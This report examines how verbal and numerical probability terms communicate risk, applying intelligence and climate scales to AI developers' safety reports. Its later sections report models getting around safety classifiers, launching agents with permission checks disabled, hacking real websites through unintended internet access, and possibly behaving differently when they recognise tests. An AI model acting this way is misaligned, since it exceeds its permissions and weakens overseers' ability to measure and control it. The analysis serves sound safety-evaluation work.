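Intelligence analysts also disagree, as Wark's 1964 survey showed. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian analysts on a training course how well various probabilities fitted common terms. The best fit for "remote chance" averaged 23%, although ICD 203 defines "remote" as 1–5%, and was a little higher than the 19% for "very unlikely". The answers varied widely, so a few unusually high ones may have raised the average. Most readings from a second group, 27 British analysts, were closer to the American definitions than to those of Britain's Defence Intelligence.

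There is less evidence about officials who make decisions, because the larger experiments all tested students or the general public. However, Wark's policy officers agreed with one another about as much as the analysts did. None of these studies tested people who approve the training or release of AI systems, and none used a real safety briefing.

Unlike online volunteers, approvers see the same terms repeatedly, can attend a training session, and can ask the writer what a word means, so the pull towards 50% might be weaker among them. Assuming that they agree with one another would be riskier, because researchers have found wide disagreement in almost every group they tested, including specialists who use the words at work. A company could quickly check whether its board members agree by asking each of them to write down a percentage for each term.

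### Setting the ranges from ordinary usage

Committees of experts chose most of the existing ranges without testing how readers used the words. Ho and colleagues instead tried two ways of finding out what people already mean by the words and setting the ranges to match.

The simpler way to set the boundary between two terms uses each person's best estimate for each term. If many people choose 10% for "very unlikely" and many choose 25% for "unlikely", with some overlap in between, the boundary goes at the number in between that people choose equally often for either term.

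The second way also accounts for the range of probabilities a word can cover. For each person and term, the researchers score every probability from 0 to 1 by how well it fits the term. For one person, 10% might fit "very unlikely" perfectly and score 1, while 20% fits it partly and scores 0.4. These scores make up a membership function. The researchers average the functions across the sample, then assign each term the range of probabilities that fit it better than they fit any other term.

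Using the answers of about 340 Americans from the 2014 study, Ho and colleagues derived these ranges:

| Term | IPCC | From best estimates | From membership functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

They then checked the ranges against British and Australian readers' answers for the IPCC's sentences. Only 27% of the British estimates and 25% of the Australian ones fell within the IPCC's ranges, although these readers had access to its table. The ranges from membership functions contained 50% of the British estimates and 45% of the Australian ones, and the ranges from best estimates contained 44% and 41%.

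Wider ranges capture more answers, but that isn't the main reason for the improvement. Numbers picked at random from 0 to 100 would fall in the IPCC's ranges about 22% of the time and in the membership-function ranges 25% of the time. Readers' answers fell in the IPCC's ranges only slightly more often than random numbers would.

The British and Australian readers never saw the new ranges, so the test shows that the ranges fit how people use the words, but not that a report that used them would be easier to understand. Some of the ranges would also be strange in practice. An author could call a 42% chance "likely", because the researchers had only four terms to cover the whole scale and none was for the middle.

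The second test used eight terms from intelligence reports. The 34 Canadian analysts rated how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, fitted each term. The researchers turned these ratings, called membership functions, into a range for each term and checked the ranges against the readings of the 27 British analysts. On average, 79% of the readings matched these ranges, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the British one. Ranges from a simpler method, based on best estimates, matched 58%, hardly better than the official scales. The samples are small, but membership functions did much better than both official scales.

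Most of that advantage over the American scale came from the two ends of the scale. When the researchers left out "remote chance" and "almost certainly", the American scale did about as well as theirs. The Canadian analysts had hardly distinguished "remote chance" from "very unlikely", or "almost certainly" from "very likely".

This makes the method less useful for catastrophic risks. It can show that readers treat "remote chance" and "very unlikely" as synonyms, but it can't supply a word for 1% if they don't have one. Following ordinary usage would mean using the same term for a 2% risk and a 12% risk. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for very small ranges, such as 0–1%, but readers would have to learn these new meanings. Ho and colleagues recommend deriving a separate scale for each field, so an AI developer using their method would have to survey its own approvers rather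 than copy the ranges that fitted Canadian analysts.

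## Do numbers serve decision-makers better than words?

Readers understand the intended probability more accurately from a number than from a word, and adding the word beside the number doesn't seem to help further. It is less clear that numbers lead to better decisions. National security professionals became more cautious when they read numbers, but more overconfident when they had to give their own.

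### Words, ranges or both

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, analysed answers from 1,202 Canadian and American adults. Participants read a senior intelligence analyst's forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians in a humanitarian crisis. The forecast gave the probability that half of them would survive or, in another version, die. One group saw only the word "likely" or "unlikely", a second saw the hybrid format, with NATO's range after the word (60–90% for "likely", 10–40% for "unlikely"), and a third saw only the range. Everyone had just seen NATO's table of terms, though half of the word-only group saw a version without percentages. After reading the forecast, participants gave their best, lowest and highest estimates of the probability the analyst had in mind.

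The researchers measured agreement with NATO's scale in three ways: how many best estimates fell within the official range, how far each best estimate was from the middle of that range, and how much of each reader's own range lay inside the official one. The results below are for the 902 participants who saw the full table.

| What the forecast contained | Best estimates within the official range | Average distance from the middle of the range | Share of the reader's range inside the official one |
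|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 40% | 21 points | 40% |
| Word and range | 69% | 14 points | 72% |
| Range | 69% | 15 points | 75% |

The differences between the last two rows were not statistically significant on any of the measures.

People who saw only the words could hardly tell "likely" from "unlikely", and the median estimate for both was about 50%. More than a third of them answered between 49% and 51%, compared with 6% of those who saw only the range. Some of them probably meant "I have no idea", which is how people often use "fifty-fifty". About 11% of the word-only group answered 50% and gave no range around it. Mandel and Irwin suspect these people can't translate a probability word into a number at all, although this subgroup did no worse than others on a test of basic mathematics. The words still did worse when the researchers left out everyone who had answered about 50%.

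The forecast "It is unlikely that half of these civilians will survive" could mean that fewer will survive or that more will. All the groups faced this ambiguity, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. A bigger concern is that people who saw a range could simply copy a number from the screen. Even so, 31% of those who saw only a range gave a best estimate outside it, so some of these online volunteers were probably not reading closely.

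The experiment doesn't show that the word does any harm in the hybrid format. Mandel and Irwin object to that format mainly because readers can misunderstand the range. In "likely (60–90%)", the range defines the word and is the same for every "likely" event, but a reader may take it as the analyst's uncertainty about this particular event. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a safeguard will fail at 60–65%. The hybrid format would give the reader 60–90%, with a midpoint of 75%, but without the word the evaluator could print "60–65%".

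They also cite an earlier experiment in which participants overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment when they read a fraction such as "up to 1 in 10". Participants overestimated the risks far more when the fraction came with a word such as "common".

### The case against verbal scales

Some researchers think organisations should give up verbal probability scales. The argument began in climate science, when Lewis, King and colleagues (2019) proposed standard terms for the results of attribution studies, which estimate how far climate change altered the chance of a particular heatwave or flood. They expected the terms, set out in *Toward calibrated language for effectively communicating the results of extreme event attribution*, to make communication clearer.

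Mandel, Wallsten and Budescu (2021) replied in *Numerically Bounded Linguistic Probability Schemes Are Unlikely to Communicate Uncertainty Effectively* that a large body of research on how people interpret probability words shows that scales assigning numerical ranges to those words don't work. If an organisation insists on using such a scale, they want it to derive the ranges from evidence about how its readers use the words. Budescu was criticising an approach he had spent years trying to improve, and had already helped to develop methods for deriving ranges this way with Ho and colleagues.

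A verbal scale with numerical ranges is unlikely to make up for poor numeracy, although one defence of verbal scales is that many readers struggle with numbers. Readers must understand percentages and remember which word goes with which range. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, people with weaker mathematical skills agreed less with NATO's scale.

The percentages in NATO's table seem to help little when readers have to remember them. On two of the three measures, people who saw the table did no better than people who saw only the list of words. On the third, the overlap between ranges, the percentages raised agreement only from 33% to 40%.

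A table elsewhere in a document informs readers poorly, as the critics say, but a scale can still help writers discover a disagreement like the one in 1951. Mandel and Irwin accept that a scale may be better than nothing where ease of writing matters most, since it can steer writers away from the vaguest phrases. But a scale can also make a vague phrase official, as the British scale did with "realistic possibility".

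Writing down percentages would expose the same disagreements, and would also show how large they are.

### How much accuracy the bands lose

Others besides Kent's "poets" have objected that percentages are falsely precise. The National Intelligence Council wrote in 2007 that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction.

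This objection is partly testable. If forecasters can't tell 60% from 70%, rounding their forecasts to a few broad bands shouldn't make them less accurate. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers, who answered 380 questions on topics such as elections, economic growth and nuclear tests.

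The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

They then moved each forecast to the middle of its band and scored it again. Under ICD 203, a forecast of 78% is "likely" (55–80%), so it becomes 67.5%. If the event happens, the score worsens from 0.048 to 0.106. A forecast of 57% also becomes 67.5%, and in the same case its score improves from 0.185 to 0.106. If the finer distinctions were only noise, these gains and losses should roughly cancel out over many forecasts.

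They didn't cancel out. The table shows how much the Brier scores worsened on average. Superforecasters are the people who finished in the top 2% in a tournament year.

| Forecasters | ICD 203 bands | Seven equal bands | Three equal bands | Two equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
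| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The three-band column represents low, moderate and high confidence when readers treat those levels as probabilities. The two-band column represents phrases such as "we assess", which mean only that the writer thinks a claim is more likely true than false.

Most forecasters lose very little accuracy by using the ICD 203 bands. The 0.7% loss is real but hardly justifies rewriting a directive. The best forecasters lost 6.1% on average, but their median loss was only 1.7%, so a few questions account for much of the average. An organisation with excellent forecasters would lose some of their accuracy by using the official words, and much more by reporting only a confidence level.

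ICD 203 did better than seven equal bands because its bands are narrow at both ends. With equal bands, superforecasters lost 86% on average for forecasts in the lowest and highest bands, but only 2% in the middle one. Precision therefore matters most for very small and very large probabilities. This is a problem for any scale that uses one term for everything under 10%, as NATO's does.

The objection about false precision has some merit. The researchers also used a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. On that measure, rounding the most extreme forecasts to the midpoint of an equal-width band slightly improved forecasters' scores overall, and some people who said 1% would have scored better by saying 7%.

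The tournament also can't show whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk. If the event doesn't happen, a 1% forecast scores 0.0001 and a 0.01% forecast scores almost exactly 0, so it would take thousands of questions to learn which was better. Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, so the results may not apply to risks many years away. The questions didn't cover present facts, such as whether a model already has a dangerous capability. Friedman and colleagues expect people to make finer distinctions about the present than about the future, but they had no data to test this.

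Their calculation also leaves out most of the cost of using words, because it treats each word as the exact middle of its band. Real readers are much less accurate. If the true chance of an event is p and a reader believes it is q, the reader's expected Brier score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose an evaluator correctly puts a risk at 8%. A reader who sees "8%" can expect a Brier score of 0.074. A reader who sees "very unlikely" and takes it as 12.5%, the middle of the ICD 203 band, can expect 0.076, which is about 3% worse. But the typical reader in Budescu's Illinois experiment took "very unlikely" to mean 33% when the sentence had no range. That reader can expect 0.136, which is 85% worse than the score with "8%". Readers' misunderstanding of the words is therefore a stronger reason to print numbers than the detail writers lose by rounding.

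### Whether numbers make people too ready to act

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. As Friedman and colleagues recount, they told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. He approved the invasion, and it failed. Nobody can know whether reading "30%" would have changed his decision, but he would have known what his advisers thought.

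Opponents of numbers also fear that leaders will be too willing to act on a guess if it comes with a percentage. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested such concerns in survey experiments with national security professionals and found the opposite. Respondents who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information.

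That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the decisions were better. Less support for a risky action is an improvement only if people supported it too strongly before. The result is also hard to apply to AI developers. In a release decision, the risky action is usually to go ahead, so numbers might make approvers more careful. But the probability in a safety briefing is often the chance of harm, while a military plan usually comes with a chance of success, so a low number that would discourage a military planner would reassure someone approving a release.

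Another worry is anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their later estimates towards it. An approver who reads "20%" may move only to 25% after hearing evidence that justifies 50%. The respondents' greater interest in further information suggests that they didn't treat the number as final, though people who want more evidence may still not change their minds when it arrives. Using words doesn't remove the problem. Mandel and Irwin think readers who have no number anchor on the middle of the scale, which would help to explain why so many of them answered 50%. Approvers could reduce anchoring by writing down their own estimates before they read the evaluators' figure, much as the IPCC suggests its authors do before a discussion.

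A stronger reason for caution is that, in the same experiments, using numbers made respondents more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves. The effect was worst among the least accurate. Friedman and colleagues think training may correct this.

More recent work suggests that the problem is widespread. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 probability assessments by about 2,000 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives (judging false claims to be true). Despite strong incentives to be accurate, they shared biases common among the general public. Friedman nevertheless considers these flaws tractable.

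These findings are about how officials estimate probabilities, not how they read them, so they don't weaken the case for giving readers numbers. But readers should expect an untrained expert's "95%" to be too high, and the same expert's "almost certain" would be overconfident too. An AI developer that asked its evaluators for percentages could score them as Friedman did and show them the results. According to one analyst, the Defense Intelligence Agency failed to do this consistently in its 1976 trial.

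### Who gets the blame

Writers tend to prefer words, although readers tend to prefer numbers. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of tweets by the US National Weather Service, in which 99.9% of the probability forecasts used words. Words are easier and feel more natural to write. Writers may also prefer them because forecasts in words are hard to prove wrong.

Writers who choose words over numbers to avoid blame may be making a mistake. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked people to imagine following a financial adviser's forecast about a company's shares. The adviser gave the chance of a large rise either in words ("unlikely" or "likely") or in numbers ("about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance"). Participants then learned whether the shares had risen or fallen. They rated the adviser's accuracy, how much credit or blame the adviser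 deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future. The first experiment had 258 participants. The second had 601, and used 25% and 75% instead.

When advisers gave a low probability that shares would rise and the shares rose anyway, those who had used a number kept more credibility than those who had said "unlikely". When the shares fell, the advisers who had said "unlikely" had more credibility. When the forecast was a high probability, using a number or words made no difference to credibility.

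Collins and Mandel explain this by the direction of the phrases. Participants seem to have heard "unlikely" as advice not to buy, and judged the adviser by whether that advice turned out to be right. A 25% chance of a large gain is more ambiguous as advice, since an investor might think it worth taking. In the second experiment, participants translated "unlikely" as 48% on average, which is hardly a warning, but they still judged the adviser as if the word had been advice not to buy.

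The evidence for this explanation is somewhat inconsistent. Collins and Mandel write in their discussion that low percentages gave a less clear recommendation than "unlikely", but a sentence in their results reports the reverse. Their other comparison is more consistent. Participants thought that numbers conveyed the probability more clearly than they conveyed a recommendation, and that "unlikely" did the opposite.

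The result gives writers a poor incentive. Suppose a well-calibrated evaluator reports many risks of about 20%. In about four cases out of five the harm doesn't occur, and the evaluator would have earned more credit by writing "unlikely". Giving the number would protect the evaluator's reputation only in the fifth case. This extrapolates from one story about shares, and Collins and Mandel suggest that people might react differently to possible losses or threats to life. But if the extrapolation holds, an organisation can't rely on concern for reputation to make its writers choose numbers, and would have to require them.

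Collins and Mandel recommend keeping forecasts separate from advice. An evaluator who thinks a model is safe enough to release should say so and give reasons, rather than leave the approver to infer it from the word "unlikely".

### Claims that seem to have no number

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that for some matters there is no scientific basis for calculating a probability: "We simply do not know." Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, note that many people still doubt that a unique event can have a probability. For example, Greece will either leave the eurozone or stay, and nobody can repeat the decade a thousand times to count how often it leaves.

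However, people can report how strongly they believe something, and others can check how accurate those reports are. In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) argues that assessments of international politics can be useful even though they are subjective, and that officials who avoid them make worse decisions. The tournament supports this view for questions that close within months. The forecasters could not look up a frequency for most of the questions, but their fine distinctions still carried some information.

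Switching to words doesn't help a writer who has no basis for a number. ICD 203 defines "unlikely" as a 20% to 45% chance, so an analyst needs evidence for that range before using the word.

Sometimes a probability is hard to state as a number because the event is vague. According to *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, the precision of an event limits how precise anyone's uncertainty about it can be, which in turn limits how precise the wording should be. "The model will cause serious harm" is too vague for a percentage, but a briefing could give one for "A novice with the model will complete this laboratory protocol within eight weeks."

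The same review partly defends words because, unlike a single figure, they can convey which values within a range the writer thinks more plausible, and perhaps other parts of the writer's opinion. That helps only if readers understand what the writer meant, and few readers in the experiments did.

For some claims, a writer may be unable to give a useful probability range even after defining the event. An evaluator who thinks the chance could be anything from 1% to 90% should print that range or decline to give a likelihood, and explain what is missing. The IPCC's rules allow authors to report the evidence and the level of agreement without a likelihood. If a rule required a percentage for every claim, writers would invent some of them, and approvers couldn't tell those from the rest.

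### What to print with the number

A number is even easier to quote without its basis than a word is. A slide may have room for "20%" but not for an explanation that the figure rests on two days of testing. The basis and the range are safest in the same sentence as the figure, where someone would have to delete them deliberately.

Mandel and Irwin cite research in which readers drew different conclusions from the same numerical range, depending on what they already believed. An approver who wants to release a model may read "10–40%" as about 10%, while a worried colleague may read it as about 40%. They also cite research showing that adding a best estimate reduces such differences, so "20%, with a range of 10–40%" is better than the range alone.

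The reader also needs to know what would change the estimate. ICD 203 already asks analysts to name such signs where appropriate, and Friedman and Zeckhauser treat responsiveness to new information as one of the three parts of confidence. An evaluator could write:

> We estimate a 20% chance, with a range of 10–40%, that the model would let a novice complete the protocol. We base this on two days of testing by six specialists. A one-month trial with novices would probably move our estimate to about 5% or about 50%.

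An approver can check whether those figures are consistent. The present estimate must equal the average of the possible estimates after the trial, weighted by their chances. An estimate of 20% therefore requires a two-thirds chance of ending at 5% and a one-third chance of ending at 50%. If the evaluators instead thought the two results equally likely, their present estimate should be 27.5%, and they should either change the 20% or explain the difference.

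The approver also learns that waiting a month has a one-in-three chance of revealing a much greater danger than the present figure suggests, which neither "unlikely" nor "20%" alone would convey.

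## How do AI safety reports state likelihood and confidence now, and would the existing scales fit them?

AI developers usually describe their most serious risks in words such as "very low" rather than percentages. The intelligence and climate scales would make some of these statements more precise, particularly judgments about what a model can do. They work badly for the risk of catastrophe, because neither scale distinguishes between chances below 1%.

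### What Anthropic calls "very low"

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and, on a separate schedule, a Risk Report that covers all its models. Both rate the risk of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The main worry is that a model that people rely on heavily and that has access to important systems could make a later global catastrophe more probable, for example by sabotaging safety research.

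In a trial run for these reports, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The report itself (Anthropic, 2025) uses the phrase "not completely negligible". For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped "completely", leaving "not negligible". Later ratings appear in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, and the system cards for later models.

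| Model | Date | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | October 2025 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
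| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Low rather than very low |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Low |

None of these ratings comes with a percentage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains "very low" only by comparing the model with earlier ones. Those comparisons matter because the label didn't change even when Anthropic thought the risk had risen with Mythos Preview. ICD 203 calls for analysts to make the same kind of comparison with earlier judgments.

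A comparison is also easy to lose in a summary. The alignment risk section of the Opus 5 card gives the full rating, "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", but the executive summary gives only "very low". An approver who read only the summary would miss the increase.

Anthropic is much more precise about capabilities. The same card puts Opus 5 at 162.1 on an index that combines 40 benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3. It puts Mythos 5 at 161.3 and describes the two scores as statistically indistinguishable. Benchmarks produce data for such intervals, but nobody has data on catastrophes that models have caused. Even so, an approver has to decide, without guidance from the card, whether "very low" means 1 in 50 or 1 in 50,000.

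The rating would also be hard to check later. It has no time period, and it concerns whether a model's actions "substantially raise the odds" of a catastrophe, which they might do even if no catastrophe follows.

### Why the rating rose to "low"

Anthropic rated Opus 5 "very low" in July and Opus 5.5 "low" in September. Because it changed its assessment in August, the two labels can't show that the newer model was more dangerous, though an approver who compared the cards might conclude that.

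Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim review of the August report, the blogger thezvi says that Anthropic's arguments still led to "very low", but that the company chose "low" out of caution because it was less sure of them.

An American intelligence analyst would have to separate the two statements:

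> We judge that the risk is very low. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because our monitoring missed several incidents during cybersecurity tests.

From this version, an approver can tell that the argument is weaker, while "low" could mean either a weaker argument or a higher estimate. Anthropic's approach is still defensible, because doubt about an argument that a risk is tiny should usually raise the estimate. Suppose a developer puts a risk at 0.1%, then comes to think there is a 10% chance that its reasoning is wrong and the true figure is 3%. Its new estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3%, or 0.39%, almost four times the old one. thezvi doubts several of Anthropic's arguments but agrees that uncertainty alone justifies "low".

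Anthropic doesn't seem to have treated uncertainty the same way throughout the report. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the cybersecurity implications, the risk from automated research and development stayed at "low" but "with noticeably less conviction", because models had become too capable for the best tests. If that reading is right, lower confidence changed one label but not another, and an approver would need to read the reasoning to find out which labels reflect the lower confidence.

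The August report also made an earlier rating look worse. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block dangerous answers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It discovered that for eleven months the classifiers had not covered all of its traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap as the most serious matter in the report. The earlier rating depended on the assumption that the classifiers were running, and no other wording would have revealed that this was false.

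### A risk rating is not a likelihood

The scales in ICD 203 and the IPCC's guidance describe how probable something is, but risk normally also includes how bad it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) draws on an international safety standard that defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. In Anthropic's August report, as thezvi describes it, misalignment risk similarly means the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

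Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths and a 1-in-10 chance of 10,000 deaths both come to 1,000 expected deaths, so both risks would get the same rating on this definition, although one is a hundred times as probable. Replacing a "low" risk rating with "unlikely" would therefore change the claim. SiliconANGLE presented a risk rating as a probability in this way when it reported that Anthropic had estimated a "very low" chance of such harm.

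The report's supporting claims do use likelihood terms, so a scale can be tested on them. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, widespread misalignment that it hasn't noticed, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Under ICD 203, "very unlikely" means 5–20%. "Somewhat likely" isn't on the list, but if it means the same as "likely" (55–80%), the safeguards have a 20–45% chance of failing. Multiplying the ranges gives a 1–9% chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards don't contain it.

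Almost nobody would call a 9% chance of that "very low" risk, so Anthropic presumably has much smaller numbers in mind. The IPCC's terms give 0–10% for the misalignment and 0–34% for the failure of safeguards, or up to 3.4% for both. That range includes whatever Anthropic means, but also values that would alarm most approvers. If Anthropic adopted either scale without changing its words, it would publish claims it probably doesn't believe. It would have to decide on its numbers first, and that may be the most useful result of adopting a scale.

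### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical. The framework defines what a model must be able to do to count as Critical, but "cannot rule out" has no such definition and no probability attached to it.

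Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's estimate changed in those 25 days. OpenAI may have thought the chance was 10% in August and then found new evidence, or it may have thought Critical was probable from the start. Anyone who applied the National Intelligence Council's old definition of the phrase, which implied that the event was unlikely, would have been surprised in September.

The phrase makes more sense as a statement about tests. Developers often use what Anthropic calls "rule-out" evaluations, which test a model on tasks it would need to master before it could be dangerous. If the model fails, the developer can conclude that the danger is absent, but a pass only means that the test can't rule the danger out. The Opus 5 card reports that the model beat the top human thresholds on all but two of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so the company stopped counting them as evidence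 that the model was below its risk threshold.

"Cannot rule out" then means that the tests that could have ruled out the danger did not, but it doesn't indicate how likely the danger is. That may be enough if the developer's policy is to apply stricter safeguards until it can exclude the danger, because the approver knows what to do. An approver who must weigh the danger against the downsides of a delay also needs an estimate of its likelihood.

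Anthropic handles a similar problem with biological weapons by "conservatively" treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold. In the Opus 5 card, it admits that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. It applies the safeguards anyway and calls the remaining risk "low but still not negligible". For the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, it "determined" that Opus 5 fell short. Six weeks later it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 also fell short. ICD 203 would suit these judgments well because each is about whether a model has crossed a defined threshold. An evaluator could write that Mythos 5.1 is "unlikely (20–45%)" or "very unlikely (5–20%)" to have crossed the higher threshold, which would tell an approver how uncertain the judgment is.

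### Outside reviewers and AI reviewers

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, does not think Anthropic's February 2026 report adequately supports its conclusion that the risk from automated research is "very low" (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). The report's argument relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff. METR's verdict concerns the evidence, so it belongs on a confidence scale. It doesn't imply that the risk is high, although a reader who sees only that METR rejected "very low" could easily think so.

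Anthropic's models help assess themselves. The cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each contain a section called "Claude's review of this assessment", and the August Risk Report also includes a review by Claude. The cards also use automated audits, in which software tests a model's behaviour over many conversations. According to thezvi, Claude questioned one of the Risk Report's reassurances. Anthropic knows what its alignment tests measure and might end up training models that do well on the tests without being safer.

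That is a sensible criticism, and Anthropic published it. These reviews show that an AI can comment on a safety report before approvers read it, but not that an AI wrote one. They can't replace an outside review, because a model may share the weaknesses of the assessment it is checking. thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but didn't.

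### What 300 clean tests can show

Some safety claims rest on counts, and for these an evaluator can calculate what the evidence supports. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 independent tests of a safeguard and it never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n tests is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make a clean run even less probable. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

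1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 tests this gives 0.99%. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 tests with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

The bound differs from the evaluator's best estimate. If every failure rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally plausible before the tests, the best estimate after 300 tests without a failure would be 1/302, or about 0.33%. The "95%" describes how often the method gives a bound at or above the true rate, which is unrelated to "high confidence" in ICD 203 or the IPCC's guidance. A briefing that mentions both "95% confidence" and "moderate confidence" therefore uses "confidence" in two different senses.

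Neither official scale describes the result well. The lowest term in ICD 203, "almost no chance", starts at 1%, just above the bound, so every failure rate up to the bound falls below the scale. The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" covers 0–1% and so fits the result, but it would fit equally well after 30,000 clean tests, a hundred times as many.

The difference matters because people use AI models so often. The table shows what various failure rates would mean over ten million uses.

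| Failure rate per use | Expected failures | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | Almost no chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | No term | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 0.001% | 100 | No term | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 0.00001% | 1 | No term | Exceptionally unlikely |

The last row also shows how much a probability depends on the unit it covers. A failure with a 1-in-10-million chance of happening in any one use has a 63% chance of happening at least once in ten million uses, which an analyst following ICD 203 would call "likely". Both figures are correct, so the writer has to specify whether a probability is for each use, each year or the whole period of release.

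For harms that occur in individual uses of a model, a rate is usually better than any likelihood term. Anthropic already reports rates in some places. Its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found "rare" cases in which the model got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and "very rare" cases in which it launched other agents with permission checks disabled. The card also gives a rate for these cases, fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (a completion is one response from the model). That figure corrects any reader who took "rare" to mean 10%, as people on average do with medicines. The reader would still need the total number of completions, because 0.01% of a billion is 100,000.

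Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish users' tasks in these cases and had no aims of its own, so the rate measures unwanted behaviour, not catastrophes. Even one catastrophe may be too many. Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) cites this figure as an analogy but warns against using it as a target for AI, which lacks aviation's stable conditions and accident statistics. By the formula above, showing through testing alone that the aviation target had been met would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

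### Why a test rate may not hold in real use

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that testers notice every failure. AI evaluations can violate all three assumptions.

If the 300 tests are 30 rewordings of each of ten scenarios, and the model always responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, the evaluator has effectively run ten tests. The upper bound is then 26% rather than 1%. If testers notice only half of all failures, 300 tests with no observed failures give a bound of about 2%.

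Anthropic's experience shows that missed failures are a practical problem. According to thezvi, its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times in one set of evaluations, and in three of those cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed the hacks only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. At a rate of three in 141,006, or about 1 in 47,000, an evaluator running 300 tests would see no such incident more than 99% of the time, and ten million uses would produce about 210.

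Real users also differ from testers. An attacker keeps searching for a prompt that works, rather than choosing prompts at random, and then shares it. A model that fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts can fail every time for someone who has that prompt. Navaie argues more broadly that the possible uses of a general-purpose model have no practical limit, so no finite set of tests can establish how often it will fail.

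A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of this "evaluation awareness" in Opus 5 but thought it "unlikely" that the awareness had significantly undermined the results. This is one of the most important judgments in the card because many other findings depend on it, yet under ICD 203 "unlikely" can mean a probability as high as 45%.

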